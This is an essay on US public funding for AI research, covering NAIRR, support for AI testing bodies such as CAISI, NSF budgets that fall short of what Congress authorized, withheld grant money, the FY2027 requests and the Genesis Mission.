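Dependence on companies is a more serious worry than profit. A researcher who relies on a company's donated or discounted computing may hesitate to publish work that embarrasses it, and the company can change its terms. Publicly owned machines, such as those at the Department of Energy's national laboratories, would avoid this problem, but they take years to build and AI chips become outdated quickly. Using both seems sensible, with the public machines reserved for work a company might dislike.

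NAIRR would let many more people test, take apart and improve smaller models, but it would not let universities train models that rival the leading companies' best. It would cost between 1% and 2% of the commission's $32 billion.

### Testing and safety research

If public money should go to research that companies neglect, someone has to identify that research. NSCAI's list of 11 neglected research areas is now partly out of date. It included autonomous AI systems and progress toward more general AI, which companies now pursue with enormous budgets. Testing, robustness (whether a system keeps working under attack or in unfamiliar conditions) and risk assessment, which were also on the list, are better candidates for public money today. Companies do work on all three, but a company gains little from a test that its competitors can also use, and it may be hurt by one that its own model fails.

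The main US body for this work is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It has carried out more than 40 evaluations of frontier models, according to deBlanc-Knowles and Pan. Its budget is very small. The explanatory statement for the FY2026 spending agreement, as quoted by the budget news service Federal Budget IQ, directs at least $55 million to AI research and measurement at NIST and up to $10 million to expanding NIST's AI work through the center.

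In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill that would establish the center in law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee has recommended, in general terms, support for AI research at NIST and NSF in FY2027. Neither the bill nor the recommendation provides money by itself.

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute shows what a public evaluator can produce. It tests frontier models, and in 2024 it released Inspect, free software that anyone can use to run such tests. Few companies would have much reason to build and maintain such a tool for their competitors. The institute also now leads the international network of government AI evaluators, a role the United States used to hold.

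Companies could instead pay for the testing themselves or let outside auditors in. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to embed evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. That could be more access than a government office gets through voluntary cooperation.

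But the company still controls much of what the public learns. After assessing Anthropic, METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers. That may well be a good reason, but it means outsiders have to take much of the assessment on trust.

A government evaluator would face some of the same limits, since it also has to protect trade secrets and CAISI depends on companies' cooperation. A law requiring access could fix that, but money cannot. Public funding could instead pay for better methods of measurement. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to read it. Better methods would help company staff and private auditors as well as the government,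 which makes them a natural thing for the public to fund.

Safety research can also make AI more capable. For example, OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed setting limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would not cross these limits until they could monitor their models better. Kaplan notes that pretraining loss is also an excellent research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be. Better ways of measuring it could therefore help companies build stronger models as well as slow down.

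This objection matters most to people who want safety research in order to reduce risk. Those who mainly want to stay ahead of China may welcome the side effect. When a safety method also improves a product, companies have a reason to pay for it themselves, so public money would do more good if spent on independent testing and on research with no obvious commercial use. That work could use many times CAISI's present budget, but a hundredfold increase would raise that budget to only $1 billion a year.

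## What Congress and the White House promised and what they paid for

Congress endorsed much faster growth in public research in August 2022, when it passed the CHIPS and Science Act. The act authorized $81 billion for NSF over five years, according to Widder (2026), an essay in *IMHO* by a longtime advocate for the agency. Of that, $20 billion was for a new Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships (TIP), which was to do some of the work NSCAI had proposed for a National Technology Foundation. The act itself funded the subsidies for chipmakers, but NSF's money depended on later appropriations, and most of the promised increase never came.

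The table shows NSF's total budget in billions of dollars. The FY2023 appropriation includes supplemental funds.

| Fiscal year | Authorized | Appropriated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11.9 | 9.9 | 83% |
| 2024 | 15.6 | 9.1 | 58% |
| 2025 | 16.7 | 9.1 | 54% |
| 2026 | 17.8 | 8.8 | 49% |
| 2027 | 18.9 | not settled | |

Over the first four years, Congress provided about $37 billion of the $62 billion it had authorized. Congress has authorized a doubling of NSF's budget four times in twenty years and has never funded one (Widder 2026, *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*). A 2002 law, for example, authorized an increase from $5.5 billion to $9.8 billion, but NSF received only $5.9 billion in the final year. After inflation, NSF's FY2026 budget is almost the same as its FY2006 budget.

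AI funding at NSF came closer to its authorized level than the agency's budget as a whole did. The CHIPS and Science Act names AI as a key technology, along with others such as quantum computing and biotechnology, but does not reserve a share of the $20 billion for it. The National AI Initiative Act is more specific and authorized $1.06 billion for AI at NSF in FY2025. NSF's AI funding that year was about $890 million, or 84% of the authorized amount. Since the agency's total budget was flat, some of the AI money probably came from other fields.

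### The Senate roadmap

In May 2024, four senators, Democrats Chuck Schumer and Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, published a roadmap called *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. It called for at least $32 billion a year for nondefense AI as soon as possible, a figure it took from NSCAI. Schumer was then the Senate majority leader, so the proposal carried more political weight than the commission's.

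The senators wanted emergency appropriations to close the gap and regular yearly bills to cover later needs. Emergency money would have avoided the budget caps then holding down NSF's funding. The roadmap's priorities included research at many agencies, NAIRR and the unfunded parts of the CHIPS and Science Act, but also election security grants and better technology for the office that enforces export controls. The roadmap gave no amounts for individual items, so it did not fix the main weakness of the commission's figure.

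The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, published a "shadow report" with allied organizations. They objected that the roadmap suited the industry by offering a great deal of money for innovation and little firm regulation. They were objecting to that balance more than to public research.

Congress passed no emergency package. It funded research in FY2025 at FY2024 levels, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026). Despite bipartisan support for the $32 billion goal, Congress did not increase NSF's appropriation.

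### The AI Action Plan and the FY2026 request

In July 2025, the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which called for investment in new approaches to AI, in AI for science, and in making AI systems easier to understand and control. The plan included no dollar figure for any of this research.

Two months earlier, the administration had sent Congress an FY2026 budget request that would have cut federal AI research, including military research, from about $4.2 billion to $2.8 billion. NSF's AI funding would have fallen from about $890 million to $517 million, and NIH's from about $1.26 billion to $750 million. Those two agencies accounted for almost two-thirds of the proposed cut.

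The administration's proposed cuts would have reduced core AI funding by 22% and cross-cutting AI funding by 46%. AI's share of federal computing research would have stayed at 36%, so the cuts would not have favored AI as a whole over other computing research.

The National Science and Technology Council said the figures across computing research were lower partly because of efforts to find savings and partly because agencies tend to spend more than they request in priority areas. Comparing requests with each other removes the effect of that extra spending, and the FY2026 request was still about 15% below the Biden administration's $3.3 billion request for FY2025. Much of the apparent one-third cut may therefore come from comparing a request with estimated funding.

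### What Congress provided for FY2026

Congress rejected most of the proposed cuts in early 2026. It gave each of the five largest research agencies more than the president had requested, the Congressional Research Service found. NIH received $19.6 billion more than he had requested for it, and NSF received more than twice the amount he had requested for it. Compared with FY2025, NIH's budget rose by 1% and NSF's fell by 3%.

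The official count does not yet show how much of this money went to AI. The total could well exceed the $2.8 billion requested, but only if agencies spend what Congress gave them, and NSF did not spend all of its share.

NSF's main research account shows how much can change inside a flat budget. The account received $7,176.5 million in both FY2024 and FY2026. Budget tables in the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a hearing, confirm the FY2026 figure and show the same amount for FY2025. (The tables add STEM education to the research account, so one has to subtract $938.3 million from $8,114.8 million.)

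According to Widder's analysis of NSF's current spending plan, TIP grew from $618 million to $901 million, while the six older research directorates together lost $860 million, or 16%. TIP's gain accounts for only a third of that loss. Most of the rest went to agency-wide programs, mission support and polar research.

Measuring from FY2024 makes TIP's growth look especially fast. TIP had about $880 million in FY2023 and lost more than any other directorate when the budget caps took effect, so much of its later growth was a recovery. The shift is still clear from FY2021, when TIP's programs had $369 million. The older directorates have lost 17% since then, before adjusting for inflation.

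Congress had tried to prevent this by stating in its FY2026 spending agreement that no directorate should fall more than 5% below its FY2024 level, but all six older directorates fell further. These include the computing directorate, which funds much of NSF's basic AI research. So the newer directorate, which Congress created partly to speed up AI, may have grown while funding for the basic research behind AI shrank.

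### Money that NSF did not spend

NSF was also slow to hand out its FY2026 money. By mid-April it had made 613 grants, about 20% of the usual number, and awarded about a third of the usual amount of money, according to APS News' *NSF lags in grant awards and Trump again proposes deep cuts* (2026). Some delay was predictable, since Congress passed the appropriation almost four months into the fiscal year. But by late June the agency had still made only roughly half as many awards as it had by that point in 2025.

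By the end of the fiscal year, NSF had withheld $1.4 billion that Congress intended for research, about a fifth of its main research budget. Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026) quotes the New York Times describing this as a way of working around Congress. That is more than NSF's entire AI budget, but nobody has reported how much of the money would have gone to AI.

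The administration has not explained the delay in any detail. In July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told a House committee that he did not know the specifics of nearly $1 billion in held-up grants and that NSF must be "more deliberative" about what it funds, according to Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026). Widder reports that agency sources suspect money cut from core programs was going to X-Labs, a $1.5 billion TIP initiative that does not appear in the FY2026 appropriation. Staffing may also contribute to the delay, since NSF has lost about a third of its workforce since January 2025.

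NSF can normally spend its research appropriation over two years, so it may still award the withheld $1.4 billion during FY2027. The administration could instead try a *pocket rescission*, a request to cancel money so late in the fiscal year that the money expires before Congress acts. Senator Patty Murray, a Democrat, wanted limits on this tactic in the stopgap funding bill for FY2027, but the final deal left them out, according to Roll Call's *Senate’s funding patch adds Trump requests but blocks grant rule* (2026).

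After the White House requests money and Congress authorizes and appropriates it, an agency still has to award it. A large appropriation would do little for AI research if the agency held the money back.

### The FY2027 budget

The FY2027 request, from April 2026, would cut NSF again, from $8.75 billion to $4.0 billion, 79% below what the CHIPS and Science Act authorized for the year. NSF would spend $655.2 million of it on AI, according to the House Science Committee. If NSF counts AI as it did in earlier years, this is about a quarter more than the FY2026 request and about a quarter less than FY2025 funding, though AI's share of the agency's budget would be much larger than in FY2025.

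The administration was more generous to AI elsewhere. Buntz (2026) reports in *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding* that it requested $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers at two Department of Energy laboratories and protected AI within the department's science office while cutting that office by $1.1 billion. NIST would receive $73 million for AI, up from $56 million. So the administration wants to spend public money on AI, but prefers national laboratories and large machines to university grants.

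Congress has again resisted the largest cuts. The House Appropriations Committee approved $7 billion for NSF, a 20% cut. The Senate committee's draft, published in November, provides about $8.83 billion, slightly more than in FY2026, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Scientific American reported that Tom Cole, the House committee's Republican chair, defended its bill by saying it "right-sizes government" and returns agencies to their core missions. The Association of American Universities replied that the House levels were too low to keep up with China.

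Neither bill is law. Agencies are working under a stopgap that Congress passed in September and that expires on December 11, 2026 (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). Last year's final figures were closer to the Senate's than to the House's. If that happens again, NSF's budget will stay roughly flat, at less than half of its authorized level.

### The Genesis Mission

The administration's largest pledge for AI research is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy is building a platform to give researchers access to federal supercomputers, scientific data and AI tools. The mission is supposed to double the productivity of American research within a decade. In July 2026 the administration announced more than $5 billion in commitments from more than 15 agencies (White House, *Trump Administration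 Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026).

Little of the $5 billion appears to be new. Kratsios told the House committee that the money would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, and that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027. Some contributions are existing work under a new name, such as the Department of the Interior's "ongoing data collection efforts" on minerals and water.

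The clearest case of added money is a July 2025 budget law that gave the Department of Energy $150 million to prepare scientific data for AI and the National Nuclear Security Administration another $115 million for AI. Congress approved that money four months before the mission began, and the White House did not say whether the $5 billion includes it. The White House announcement also did not separate new appropriations from redirected ones, so one cannot calculate how much of the $5 billion is new.

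Skinner (2026), writing for the innovation policy group SSTI, lists some of the agencies' contributions:

- The Pentagon expects to commit over $200 million in FY2026 and over $1.3 billion in FY2027.
- NSF is awarding $400 million over four years for 20 laboratories that researchers can run remotely with AI, and $83 million for data centers and planning grants.
- NSF is also offering $100 million for new AI datasets.

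If the Pentagon's money is part of the $5 billion, it makes up about 30% of the total and does not count as nondefense research. Most of it also depends on FY2027 appropriations that Congress has not passed. Skinner describes the Energy Department's project awards alone as worth up to $5 billion, but the White House presents that sum as the total for all agencies, which fits better with what Kratsios told Congress. Companies and other partners have pledged another $800 million in nonfederal money (Department of Energy, 2026).

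Almost all of the mission is about using AI in science. The White House listed 18 challenges, including finding the causes of chronic disease, planning the electricity grid, analyzing data from telescopes and designing parts for nuclear weapons. None has better or safer AI as its main goal. The closest is a project to design more efficient chips, which could be used for AI among other things. Some projects will have to develop new AI methods along the way, and agencies may count part of that work as AI research. The official total could therefore rise without much more research on AI itself.

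Funding the use of AI in science may still be a good use of public money. If AI's spread matters more than its invention, as Recorded Future expects, then helping biologists and engineers use it could do more for the United States than another grant for AI theory. Demand is high. The Next Web's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* reports that the Department of Energy chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications. But NSCAI's $32 billion was meant mainly for research on AI, and the Genesis Mission does not replace it.

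### The administration's case for reform

The administration also argues that how the government spends research money matters more than the amount. In *Science*, a report to the president, Kratsios (2026) says scientific productivity has slowed despite growing funding. He blames paperwork, which he says takes up to half of researchers' time, and review panels that avoid risky ideas. Companies now spend about $700 billion a year on research, more than three times as much as the government and universities combined, so he thinks the government should change what it contributes.

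His first recommendation is to put individual scientists ahead of "legacy institutions". Agencies would offer more fellowships that researchers can take from one university to another, longer grants for the most promising people, and faster decisions. Reviewers could use a "golden ticket" to fund an unusual proposal that the rest of a panel disliked. More money would go to new kinds of research organizations outside universities. Agencies would also run experiments to learn which ways of awarding grants work best.

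Some of this resembles NSCAI's proposed AI Innovator Award and fellowships. Universities have also kept a major role so far. They lead 168 of the 278 Genesis projects the Department of Energy chose, while companies lead 19.

The budget requests work against the plan, however. NSF expects the FY2027 request would lower the share of proposals it funds from 18% to 7%. Researchers would then have to submit about 14 proposals per award on average, up from between five and six. This would add far more paperwork for each project, which is the problem Kratsios wants to solve.

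Critics are more worried about who will choose the projects. The White House budget office has proposed a rule that would let political appointees, rather than expert reviewers, decide which proposals receive federal money. Thousands of scientists, including several Nobel laureates, have objected that this would damage American science. Kratsios replied that too few applicants now propose groundbreaking work, and that NSF would still choose on merit. He may be right that expert panels are too cautious, but appointees might not recognize bold ideas any better, and researchers could reasonably fear political influence.

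Congress paused the rule in the September stopgap, so the pause also ends on December 11 unless Congress extends it. Several agencies have already adopted parts of the rule on their own, including political review of awards and broader powers to cancel projects, according to *Protecting Research in the Final Stretch of 2026* (Ngun, 2026). NSF has scaled back some of its changes.
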